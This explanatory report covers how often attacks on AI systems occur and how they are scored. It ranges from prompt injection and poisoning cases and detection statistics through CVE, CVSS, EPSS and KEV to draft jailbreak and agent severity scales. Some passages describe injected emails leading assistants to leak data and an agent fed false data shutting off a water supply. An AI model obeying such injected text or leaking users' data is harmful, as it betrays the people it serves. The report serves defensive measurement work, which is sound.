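| Case | Class | Real attack or exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Mass emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter | Poisoning | Real attempts by spammers |
| Racist posts taught to Microsoft's chatbot Tay | Poisoning | Real, and it worked |
| Fake faces shown to a tax authority | Evasion | Real, with a loss of $77 million |
| Wigs and fake licences shown to ID.me | Evasion | Real, according to prosecutors |
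| Copying Proofpoint's email filter to get past it | Extraction and evasion | Researchers' exercise |
| Making malware look harmless to Cylance | Evasion | Researchers' exercise |
| Poisoning a model through its software suppliers | Poisoning | Researchers' scenario |

The last case, from the security vendor Trend Micro, describes how an attacker could poison a model. It is based on conditions found in real systems, but it names no victim.

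Some real incidents in the catalogue are attacks on the systems that host AI rather than on the model itself, and involve neither poisoning nor evasion. MITRE CTID highlighted a seven-month attack on Ray clusters, which are groups of computers that share the work of running AI. In *MITRE ATLAS*, a talk for NIST, Liaghati (2025) also gave examples of malicious attacks on host systems. Buying a more robust model would not protect a company's servers from such attacks.

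The size of the ATLAS catalogue doesn't measure how often attacks happen. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025, and EC-Council's count of 68 is about double that. Attacks may have become more common, or more companies may have submitted cases. The general incident databases have the same problem, because they depend on someone noticing an attack, recognising it as one and reporting it.

The phishing detector's logs, which Apruzzese and colleagues searched, are more useful than any catalogue for estimating how often evasion happens. The 100 possible adversarial examples came from about half of the pages the detector was uncertain about in one month, which suggests about 200 for the month. That is at most about one in 1,000 of all the pages the detector analysed, not counting any that fooled it outright.

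### What a clean record proves

A company may have no incidents at all and want to know what that means. Suppose it reviews 1,000 sessions of its AI assistant and finds no successful attack. If the true rate of success is p per session, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^1,000. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

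If the assistant handles 10 million sessions a year, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 successful attacks. The company's clean record is consistent with that many attacks or with none, so 30,000 is the upper limit of what the evidence allows and should not be used as a forecast in a budget.

The calculation depends on four assumptions, and a real review may well break all of them.

- The reviewers notice every success. If they notice only a share d, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (1,000 × d). At 50% the limit rises to 60,000 attacks a year, and at 10% to 300,000.
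- The sessions are independent. If the 1,000 sessions came from 50 customers, and attackers either target a customer repeatedly or leave it alone, the review is closer to 50 observations than 1,000. The bound would then be about 6%.
- The sample is typical of the year's sessions. A review of one quiet week, or of staff testing the product, doesn't qualify.
- The rate stays the same. Attackers may start next month because the assistant has gained access to payments.

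When attacks are rare, a small sample is unlikely to show how often they happen. To bring the limit down to 10 successes a year, the company would need about 3 million clean sessions. On GitHub, a project attacked at Gemini CLI's rate of one item in 2,000 would still have a 61% chance of seeing no attack in its next 1,000 items. So maintainers who have received 1,000 clean bug reports can't tell from them whether their project is a favourite target or an average one. They would learn more from how closely it resembles projects that have been attacked.

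### Attacks that nobody noticed

There is a good case that these rates are low because attacks go undetected or unreported. Khodayari and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because their search misses injections that are unusually worded, written in most languages other than English, placed inside images, or shown only to AI visitors. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and neither it nor GitHub's public pages include private email, which an attacker would use to reach an email assistant. A successful injection can also look like an ordinary action by the agent. If an assistant forwards a message it shouldn't have, the owner may blame a bug or never find out, and a company that does find out may choose not to report it.

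Poor detection can also make attacks look more common than they are. Most of the phrases Google matched came from people discussing prompt injection, and only 43% of the Common Crawl matches that Khodayari and colleagues reviewed were real. On GitHub, 97% of the classifier's "attack" labels were wrong. A security product that reports its raw alerts as attacks could overstate the rate many times over.

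The GitHub search is also some evidence against a large number of undetected attacks in public text, because it didn't depend on known phrases and still found very few. It covered only hidden text, though, so it would have missed an attack written in plain view. It is unclear whether private channels contain many undetected attacks. The resume study shows that a company's own files can contain far more injections than the public web does, at least where thousands of people have something to gain. Nobody has published a comparable study of email assistants, and only the companies that run them could do one.

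To find out how often its agent is attacked, a company would need to log the outside text exactly as the model received it, including any hidden parts, along with where that text came from, what the user had asked for, and every action the agent took. Many systems probably don't keep these records together. A reviewer could then look for actions that follow from the outside text and not from the user's request. The company would also need to record the total number of sessions and keep the logs long enough to search them again when someone publishes a new kind of attack. These logs would contain private messages, so storing them creates a privacy risk.

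The reviewers should read a random sample of sessions as well as the ones that a detector flags. If the random sample contains attacks that the detector missed, the sceptics are right that the detector's count is too low, and the reviewers can use the sample to estimate by how much. If attacks are very rare, even a large sample may contain none, so the company also needs to test the detector directly. It can plant harmless test injections and count how many the detector catches, which gives a value for d in the formula above. It can also give agents fake passwords that no legitimate task requires, so that if anyone uses one, the company knows it has leaked.

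A company with two detectors can estimate how many attacks both missed. Suppose one finds 40 attacks, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second detector caught 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all attacks, there were about 100 in total. Together the detectors found 58, so both missed about 42. This method assumes that attacks missed by one detector are no harder for the other to catch. If both tend to miss the same clever attacks, the true total is higher.

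Companies could pool such results. MITRE CTID launched a website for sharing AI incidents in September 2024, but incident reports alone would not show how often attacks occur. Each company would also have to report how many sessions it ran, how many it reviewed and what share of test attacks its detectors caught, even for months when it found nothing.

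## What software security learned from counting and scoring vulnerabilities

Software security has the CVE list, the CVSS score, and several organisations that record which flaws attackers use. The CVE list has grown too long for anyone to fix every flaw on it, so researchers have compared ways of choosing which ones to fix.

### How a flaw gets a CVE number

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a programme that the US government funds and MITRE runs. A person who finds a flaw normally reports it to the software's developer. Many developers are CVE Numbering Authorities, which can issue a CVE number and publish a record that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025) reported that more than 460 organisations had this right in 2025. They include software companies, open-source projects and security firms. If no authority covers a product, the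 finder can request a number through a form on MITRE's website.

A CVE number shows that an authority accepted a report, which it can do without anyone reproducing the flaw. For years NIST staff provided a partial check by trying to analyse every record for the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), adding a severity score and a list of affected products. They stopped trying to analyse every record in April 2026 (NIST, 2026). They had processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that began in early 2024. They now work only on priority records and no longer routinely add their own severity score when the issuer has supplied one.

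### Why the count can grow faster than the risk

The number of new CVEs has more than doubled in a year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a firm that sells vulnerability data, had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, and that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. Both 2026 counts are also well above what forecasters expected. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) describes a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 for all of 2026, which was already 46% above the original forecast.

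Risk would double along with the count only if the new records were as dangerous as the old ones. They may not be, partly because issuers have become more active. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) found that by May the number of CVEs issued by GitHub had risen 476% on the year before. The Linux kernel project became a numbering authority in February 2024 and gives a number to almost any bug fix that might affect security. Many of those fixes would once have gone into a list of changes that few people read, and numbering them doesn't make the software more dangerous.

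People who find vulnerabilities also want credit. SQLite is a small database engine built into most phones and browsers, and its developers argue on their web page about its CVEs that finders earn rewards based on the number and severity of the CVEs they write. The developers also say that every past vulnerability in SQLite required an attacker who could run database commands of their choice or get an application to open a doctored database file, and that few applications allow either. They have an obvious interest in playing these flaws down, but other people can check the preconditions.

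Automated discovery is probably the largest cause of the increase. Cornelißen quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, who thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of it. Nobody has measured this directly, and Bressers is inferring it from the size and timing of the rise. VulnCheck could trace only 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI in the first half of 2026, and by 9 November it credited 442 to Anthropic, about 0.4% of the year's total. But most finders don't mention their tools, so Bressers may well be right.

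Automated discovery finds flaws that were already there, some of them many years old, and users are safer once they have installed the fix. Until then, publication may put them in more danger, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the developer fixed. So when the number of CVEs rises, risk could rise or fall, depending on how quickly people update.

### Fifty-four invented flaws

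Some CVE records describe flaws that don't exist. In late July 2026 a new GitHub account published advisories about SQLite and other software, and some of them became CVE records. The NVD listed two of the reported SQLite flaws at 9.8 out of 10. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, at first gave one of the two a 10.

Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, reports that the security firm JFrog checked six of the SQLite advisories. Its researchers downloaded the named versions, read the code and ran the sample attacks, none of which worked. One advisory pointed to lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file that has 2,706 lines. Another credited the fix to a release that did not change the file in question. Berger concludes that 54 of the account's 55 advisories were fabricated and that the other contained a real bug. The evidence is strongest for the six, since Berger gives few details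 about the rest beyond the result of an AI-text detector, and such detectors make mistakes. But MITRE apparently agreed, since Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, told a security mailing list on the day JFrog published its analysis that MITRE seemed to have rejected all the advisories.

Fifty-four records are about 0.05% of the year's total, so they hardly affect the count. They matter more to a company that fixes flaws in order of score, because the invented flaws scored 9.8 would have come before almost every real one. JFrog could expose them quickly because SQLite's code is public. For a closed-source product, often only the vendor could have exposed them, and nobody knows how many invented records remain on the list.

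### False reports and harmless bugs at curl

The maintainers of curl, the data transfer tool, have dealt with false vulnerability reports and then with many accurate ones. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk by the project's lead developer, shows an AI-written report that names a function curl doesn't have and includes a made-up crash. The maintainers had to check each such report before they could reject it. On 1 February 2026 they ended curl's bounty and left HackerOne, the platform they had used for it.

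The number of reports soon rose again, but the new ones were mostly accurate. Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who only wanted money, but AI tools also improved at the same time, so it's hard to say how much ending it helped. The better accuracy didn't solve the maintainers' problem. Many of the new reports describe real bugs that don't help an attacker, and several people often report the same bug because they run the same tools. Stenberg finds AI very good at spotting bugs but still weak at judging whether they matter for security.

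The maintainers take hours or days to assess a report, and longer if the report is good. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Stenberg quotes an estimate from the vendor Contrast Security for a scan of a large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and reviewing them at half an hour each would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time. Contrast sells a rival approach, but the implied rate of about $72 an hour is plausible.

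Curl has seen this increase only in vulnerability reports, not in ordinary bug reports or proposed code changes. AI tools presumably turn up bugs of every kind, so finders seem to prefer the label that earns them credit, even when there is no bounty. This supports SQLite's complaint. It also means the number of vulnerability reports depends partly on what people choose to call a vulnerability.

### How many flaws attackers use

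In July 2026 VulnCheck reported that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws it could trace to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, notes that this roughly matches the rate for all flaws. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The count excludes flaws that attackers found with AI, because attackers don't report their discoveries or credit their tools. The result shows that AI-assisted researchers aren't publishing unusually dangerous flaws, but it doesn't measure how much AI helps attackers.

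Poireault also gives figures for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings, of which 126 had become published CVEs, and VulnCheck had confirmed exploitation of one. Findings far outnumbered confirmed attacks, but outsiders can't easily exploit a flaw that Anthropic has reported only to the developer, so the unpublished findings shouldn't count as evidence that attackers aren't interested.

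For all flaws, Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck still put the exploited share at about 1.4% in mid-November. A steady share sounds reassuring, but the number of exploited flaws is the share multiplied by the total:

> 48,150 × 1.4% ≈ 670
>
> 100,222 × 1.4% ≈ 1,400

If the total number of flaws doubles and attackers still use the same share of them, they are using twice as many. A security team that could only just keep up before would fall badly behind.

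The share of published CVEs that are exploited has fallen since late 2023, when it peaked at 2.7%, according to The Next Web. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found 495 newly exploited flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published CVEs grew by 45%, so the share fell by about a quarter (1.10 ÷ 1.45 = 0.76).

The November figure is harder to interpret. If attackers had exploited 1.4% of 100,222 flaws, about 900 of the exploited flaws would have come after June, or some 200 a month, compared with 83 a month before that. Either exploitation jumped in the autumn or VulnCheck was repeating its share from the first half of the year.

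The share also depends on which exploited flaws are counted. VulnCheck seems to divide all the exploited flaws it adds in a period, whatever their age, by the CVEs published in that period. It added 884 in 2025, according to VulnCheck (2026), which is 1.8% of that year's CVEs. But only 47.7% of the 884 had 2025 CVE numbers, so attackers were seen using about 0.9% of the year's new flaws by the end of the year. That figure will rise as attackers use more of those flaws, but it is the better guide to whether they will soon use a flaw published today.

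Google's threat intelligence team found a steeper rise. It counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Zero-days (flaws that attackers use before the vendor knows of them) rose only from 8 to 11 a month (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*), so more than half of the increase came from flaws that were already public. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and published flaws than to look for new ones. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, and Google saw six groups of attackers use it after it was disclosed.

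Other organisations count differently. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts additions to the official US list of exploited flaws, and the security vendor Rapid7 (2026) reports its own count for the second quarter.

| Who counted | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws per month | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | January to June | 83 | Up 10% on the previous six months |
| CISA (US list) | January to November | 30 | Up 45% on 2025 |
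| Google | January to August | 18 | Up about two-thirds on 2025 |
| Rapid7 | April to June | 13 | Roughly steady |

The highest count is about six times the lowest, mainly because these organisations accept different evidence and see different attacks. The number of CVEs doubled, but exploitation did not double in any of these counts. The danger has probably grown, but by much less than the number of published flaws has.

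It is less clear whether the new flaws are milder. Stenberg finds that they tend to be less serious, but in Google's data, high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, slightly faster than the total. High-risk flaws still made up only 3% of disclosures.

### What goes into a CVSS score

For many years the usual way to choose which flaws to fix was to sort them by CVSS score. Someone answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, and a formula converts the answers into a number from 0 to 10. Scores of 7 or more count as high and 9 or more as critical. In version 3.1, which many records still use, the formula for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component is

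> impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
>
> exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
>
> score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 if the loss is high. The other four values describe how the attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what access rights it requires, and whether a user must act. Their most severe values are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, in that order. With these values and three high losses, the impact is 5.87 and the exploitability is 3.89, for a score of 9.8.

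The two invented SQLite flaws had exactly this score. The formula worked as designed, but nobody had checked the answers against the code.

Preconditions also change the score less than one might expect. If an attacker first needs an ordinary user account, the third value drops from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score from 9.8 to 8.8. Needing an account hardly matters on a public website where anyone can sign up, but on a hospital's internal system it excludes almost everyone in the world, and the flaw is still rated high. CVSS has optional adjustments for the owner's circumstances and for known attacks, but the score most people see doesn't include them.

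CVSS measures the severity of a vulnerability, as its documentation makes clear, and its formula has no term for how many attackers will try to exploit that vulnerability. A company that sorts vulnerabilities by CVSS score alone is treating severity as risk.

Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, tested how well CVSS scores identify the flaws that attackers use. They borrowed a method that doctors used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer, which compared smoking rates in patients with cancer and similar patients without it. Allodi and Massacci compared the share of high CVSS scores among flaws that attackers had exploited with the share among similar flaws that attackers had not exploited.

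"Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies" found that fixing a flaw because of its high CVSS score was no better than picking flaws at random. Proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack, was a much better guide, and an exploit for sale on criminal markets was the best. The evidence of exploitation came from the security company Symantec, whose products ran mostly on personal computers, and the scores came from an older version of CVSS. The exact result may not hold for servers today, but later data also show that a high score alone is a weak guide.

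A proof of concept has probably become a weaker sign since then. VulnCheck tracked public exploits for 10,480 CVEs with 2025 numbers, which would be more than a fifth of that year's total. It linked much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the most common reason VulnCheck's researchers reject a GitHub project that claims to contain an exploit is that it has no exploit code. A defender who relies on this sign now has to check that the code runs.

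### Predictions and lists of known attacks

Two newer tools address the question CVSS leaves out. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates the chance that someone will exploit a CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes updated estimates daily. The model learns from attacks that security companies' sensors have detected. Its inputs include the vendor, the type of flaw, its age and whether exploit code is public.

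An EPSS score of 5% estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited somewhere in the world, not the chance that a particular company will be attacked. It also doesn't account for what that company would lose. The model can't learn from undetected attacks, so its scores are probably too low for flaws that spies use quietly against a few targets.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue if the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of real attacks, and a clear remedy exists. A KEV entry is therefore strong evidence that attackers have used a flaw, but a flaw's absence is much weaker evidence that they haven't.

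Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, gives a current example. OpenEMR is free software that medical practices use to keep patient records. In November VulnCheck set up decoy copies of it in seven countries, and within 23 days they had recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws. None of the eight was in CISA's catalogue when Baines wrote in December, so a clinic that relied on the catalogue would have had no warning. VulnCheck has a commercial interest, since it keeps a rival catalogue and had issued many of the vulnerability records for OpenEMR itself, but its decoys recorded the attacks directly.

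Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) combines several kinds of evidence in what CISA's guide describes as a decision tree. A security team answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers lead to one of four decisions, from monitoring the flaw to acting as soon as possible.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Ease of attack and technical damage | A severity score from 0 to 10 | Whether anyone uses the flaw |
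| EPSS | Type of flaw, exploit code, past attacks | The chance of exploitation within 30 days | Attacks that sensors don't detect, and the owner's losses |
| KEV | Confirmed attacks | On the list or not | Flaws not yet used, and attacks CISA hasn't confirmed |
| SSVC | Answers about attacks, automation and effects | A decision | Flaws that are dangerous only in combination |

### Comparing two ways to choose fixes

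Two measures help compare policies for choosing which flaws to fix. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a policy fixes. Efficiency is the share of its fixes that go to exploited flaws.

> coverage = exploited flaws fixed ÷ all exploited flaws
>
> efficiency = exploited flaws fixed ÷ all flaws fixed

A company that fixes every flaw has 100% coverage but very low efficiency, while one that fixes only a single flaw that attackers are using has 100% efficiency but almost no coverage.

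FIRST has published a comparison of two policies for choosing which flaws to fix, based on 139,473 CVEs in 2023, of which attackers exploited 3,852 in the following 30 days. One policy is to fix every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 7, and the other is to fix every flaw with an EPSS score of at least 10%.

| Policy | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws fixed | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
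| CVSS of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The CVSS policy catches 731 more exploited flaws but requires 76,289 more fixes, or about 104 for each additional exploited flaw. If a team could make only 3,735 fixes and picked them at random from the flaws that score 7 or more, it would catch about 148 exploited flaws instead of 2,435.

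These figures are slightly more favorable to CVSS than Allodi and Massacci's assessment. Choosing flaws at random would have an efficiency of 2.8%, the share of all flaws that attackers exploited, so the CVSS policy's 4.0% is somewhat better than chance. Still, 96 of every 100 fixes under that policy go to flaws that nobody exploited that month.

FIRST has reason to want its own model to look good, and it tests EPSS on the same kind of sensor data it was trained on. Attacks that the sensors miss count as no attack in both training and testing, so the true coverage is probably lower than 63.2%. The comparison also treats all exploited flaws as equally harmful, although one missed flaw in a hospital's patient records system could matter more than a hundred correct fixes elsewhere.

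Part of the model's success also comes from flaws that are already publicly known to be exploited. Cisco Talos (2026), the threat research arm of the network company Cisco, looked at about 3,700 CVEs with a CVSS score of 9 or more in the first half of 2026. Only 32 had an EPSS score of at least 50%, and 25 of those were already in the KEV catalogue. A company that checks KEV daily would have known about those 25, so using EPSS with that threshold would have added only seven more.

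About 95% of the 3,700 flaws, or roughly 3,500, had an EPSS score below 5%. Attackers are unlikely to exploit any particular one of these in a given month, but if their chances of being exploited averaged 0.5%, about 18 would be exploited within 30 days. A team that ignores low scores should expect to miss a few attacks, and needs some other protection for its most critical systems.

### New deadlines for US agencies

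On 10 June 2026 CISA issued BOD 26-04, a directive that tells civilian federal agencies how quickly to fix flaws. ExecutiveGov reports that it revoked two earlier directives. The older, from 2019, set deadlines by severity for systems reachable from the internet, with 15 days for critical flaws and 30 for high ones. The other, *BOD 22-01*, created CISA's KEV catalogue in 2021 and ordered agencies to fix whatever was on it. Some accounts describe BOD 26-04 as replacing deadlines based on CVSS with ones based on SSVC, which is roughly right but omits that agencies had already spent more than four years working partly from evidence of real attacks.

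The announcement by CISA (2026) mentions neither CVSS nor SSVC. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the urgency of each fix by four questions:

- Can people reach the vulnerable system from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

The last three closely follow questions in CISA's version of SSVC, and Garrity states in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that the directive's table of deadlines uses SSVC. In September CISA (2026) confirmed the change when it announced the end of its weekly bulletin of CVSS scores. It described a move to priorities based on real-world risk "rather than severity scores alone".

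Each of the four questions has two possible answers, which makes 16 combinations. The directive sorts these into five tiers, according to Tenable, a security vendor. If all four answers are bad, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in, according to Securin, another vendor. Less urgent combinations allow 14 days, 60 days or until the next major upgrade. An agency can also change the deadline by changing the system, for example by taking it off the internet, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026.

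The approach depends on someone answering the questions. According to its directive, CISA publishes the answers to all but the first for every CVE. Garrity found that only 45.8% of CVEs had these answers, which would leave agencies to work out the rest. VulnCheck sells the missing answers, so it benefits from publicizing the gap, but anyone can check the figure against CISA's public data.

The directive also inherits the KEV catalogue's gaps. An agency that ran OpenEMR would have had to answer "no" to the second question for all eight flaws that attackers were using. Securin criticizes the directive for rating flaws one at a time when attackers combine them. In its example, one flaw lets an attacker into an internet-facing web server, and another lets someone already inside take over the network. Neither is in KEV, so the agency could put off fixing both, although together they give an outsider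 control of the network.

Ranking flaws well also doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes them. Tenable cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. At that rate, a company might gain more from fixing the remaining KEV flaws in its systems than from a better way of ranking all its flaws.

### What doesn't carry over to AI models

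Much of an AI system is ordinary software, and its owner can already use all of these tools on that part. Poireault reports that attackers have exploited software for building models, platforms for sharing computing work, gateways to AI services, and agents. Flaws in such products can have CVE numbers, fixed versions and EPSS scores, like flaws in other software.

A CVE record lists the affected versions, so an owner can look up whether they have one. Such a list would soon be out of date for the model itself. The developer of a hosted model may change its filters or hidden instructions without changing its name, so a jailbreak that worked in July may fail in August. Each customer also adds their own prompts and tools, so a jailbreak may work on one company's chatbot but not on another's that runs the same model.

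Flaws in models can also rarely be patched completely. A developer fixes a SQL injection flaw by changing a particular piece of code, and the attack then fails every time. Training a model to refuse a jailbreak usually only makes the attack less likely to work. If its success rate falls from 60% to 2% per attempt, a persistent attacker will probably still get through, and a reworded version might work more often. Coverage and efficiency both require a count of fixed flaws, and it isn't clear whether this jailbreak counts as fixed. A defender would have to estimate how much each change reduces expected loss.

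Most attacks on models have no shared identifier. GCG, an automated search for jailbreaks, appears in the literature under 29 names. Without a common name, two companies that see the same jailbreak can't easily tell that it is the same one, and nobody can count how many companies it has affected. Several developers don't accept jailbreak reports at all. A few attacks do get CVE numbers when they affect a particular product. In 2025, Microsoft issued CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw that let a malicious email extract data through its Copilot assistant.

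The greatest obstacle is that exploitation is harder to see. A sensor can often recognise an attack on a web server because the request has an unusual form. A jailbreak is written in ordinary language in a private conversation, and the developer may be the only outsider who can read it. FIRST could test EPSS on thousands of exploited flaws, but the GitHub search found only 43 attacks on AI agents, far too few to train or test a similar model.

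A security firm could set up decoy AI agents with public inboxes and fake credentials, much as VulnCheck did with OpenEMR, and publish what people send them. Decoys would work for indirect prompt injection, where the attacker has to send something to the agent, but less well for jailbreaks, because people who want a model's help will go to the model that gives the best help.

Some of SSVC's questions also apply to attacks that have no CVE number. A company can ask whether outsiders can reach its agent, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack would give them. It would have to find out for itself whether anyone is already using the attack, since no agency keeps a KEV catalogue for jailbreaks. A severity score is easier to copy because it requires no data on real attacks, and AI developers have begun to draft jailbreak scales modelled on CVSS.

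## Scoring how severe a model vulnerability is

A company that ranks software flaws by severity might want to include attacks on its AI models in the same list. The usual scales work poorly for these attacks, and several organisations have written new ones since 2023.

### Fifty-six attacks on four older scales

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applies four scales to 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, such as prompt injection and model extraction. Two of the scales are CVSS and SSVC. The third, DREAD, rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The fourth, from the software security non-profit OWASP, combines likelihood and impact.

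For the two scales with numerical ratings, they measured how much the ratings differed between attacks:

> coefficient of variation = standard deviation ÷ mean

CVSS and SSVC use categories such as "low" and "high", so their variation was measured with entropy, which is zero if every attack gets the same answer and rises as the answers become more mixed. Ratings varied very little from one attack to another. Scales with general questions did somewhat better than scales with narrow questions and fixed answers, such as CVSS.

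If every finding gets about the same score, a company can't use the scores to decide where to start. Suppose it has 56 findings, five of which would do real damage, and time to deal with ten. Choosing the ten highest-scoring findings would be little better than choosing ten at random, which would catch an average of about 0.9 of the five damaging ones (10 × 5 ÷ 56).

A scoring question doesn't help rank attacks if nearly all of them get the same answer, even when that answer is correct. For example, the CVSS question about how the attacker reaches the flaw rarely distinguishes between attacks on a hosted model, because nearly all of them arrive over a network.

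CVSS also scores losses that a jailbreak may not cause. Suppose a user gets a chatbot to write something its developer forbids. No data leaks and the service keeps running, so a rater may see no loss, which makes the CVSS 3.1 score 0. A rater who counts the forbidden answer as a low loss of integrity gets 5.3, and one who counts it as a high loss gets 7.5. The CVSS documentation, written for databases and web servers, doesn't settle which rater is right.

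The 2024 study is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models did the scoring. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI rated each attack, and the researchers averaged the ratings and reviewed the reasoning. Averaging alone removes some variation, since ratings of 2, 5 and 8 give the same result as three 5s. The researchers also tried the method on nine known software flaws. The models matched all the official CVSS values for seven of the nine, but all the official SSVC values for only one. The CVSS values had been public for years, so the models may have memorized them, which wouldn't help them score a new attack. But human raters would also have trouble scoring a jailbreak on CVSS, because the difficulty comes from its questions.

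### Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
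- Breadth is how many different targets and tasks the technique works on. It scores 0 if it works on only a single vulnerability.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that takes specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

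Capability gain, the first axis, depends on what the output adds to an attacker's knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization, the third, depends on how much the attacker needs to know about language models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 100 possible flaws and only an expert can tell which three are real, the attacker still has to supply most of the expertise.

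If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. This rule makes sense for Claude Fable 5, whose filters block many harmless requests to be more certain of catching the harmful ones. Someone who gets one of those harmless requests past the filters has jailbroken the model without gaining anything. Anthropic also wants defenders to be able to use the model to find flaws that other widely available models can find, so it sees little harm in a jailbreak that only helps someone find those flaws.

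For any other jailbreak, the rater adds up the four scores and converts the total to a level. Reviewers may raise that level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: a single output is dangerous enough on its own, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; nobody can fix the jailbreak soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other open findings.

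Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool built into a huge number of programs. When the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have given an attacker a large capability gain if no other tool could do the same. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak, producing the same model behavior, gives no capability gain and is rated CJS-0.

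A CJS level needs a date, and ideally a list of the tools the rater compared the model with, because the level can change. A company that still uses last year's levels may be worrying about jailbreaks that no longer help anyone. Levels can also rise, for example when someone publishes a technique that used to be confidential.

### A scale for AI agents

CJS rates the help that a jailbroken model gives to someone attacking other systems. It doesn't cover an attack on the model's own user, such as an email that makes an assistant forward private messages. OWASP has a scale for agents that does, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to March 2026. It starts from the flaw's CVSS score and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

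> uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
>
> AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The ten factors include whether the agent can act without a person's approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it remembers earlier sessions. Each factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor runs from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

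One of OWASP's ten worked examples is an agent that runs a city's water treatment plant. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds the agent false data, and the agent shuts off the water supply. The flaw has a CVSS score of 6.9 and the factors add up to 7.5, so the uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 2.3, and the AIVSS score is 9.2. AIVSS therefore rates the flaw as critical, while CVSS rates it as medium, which seems far too low for a flaw that can leave a city without water.

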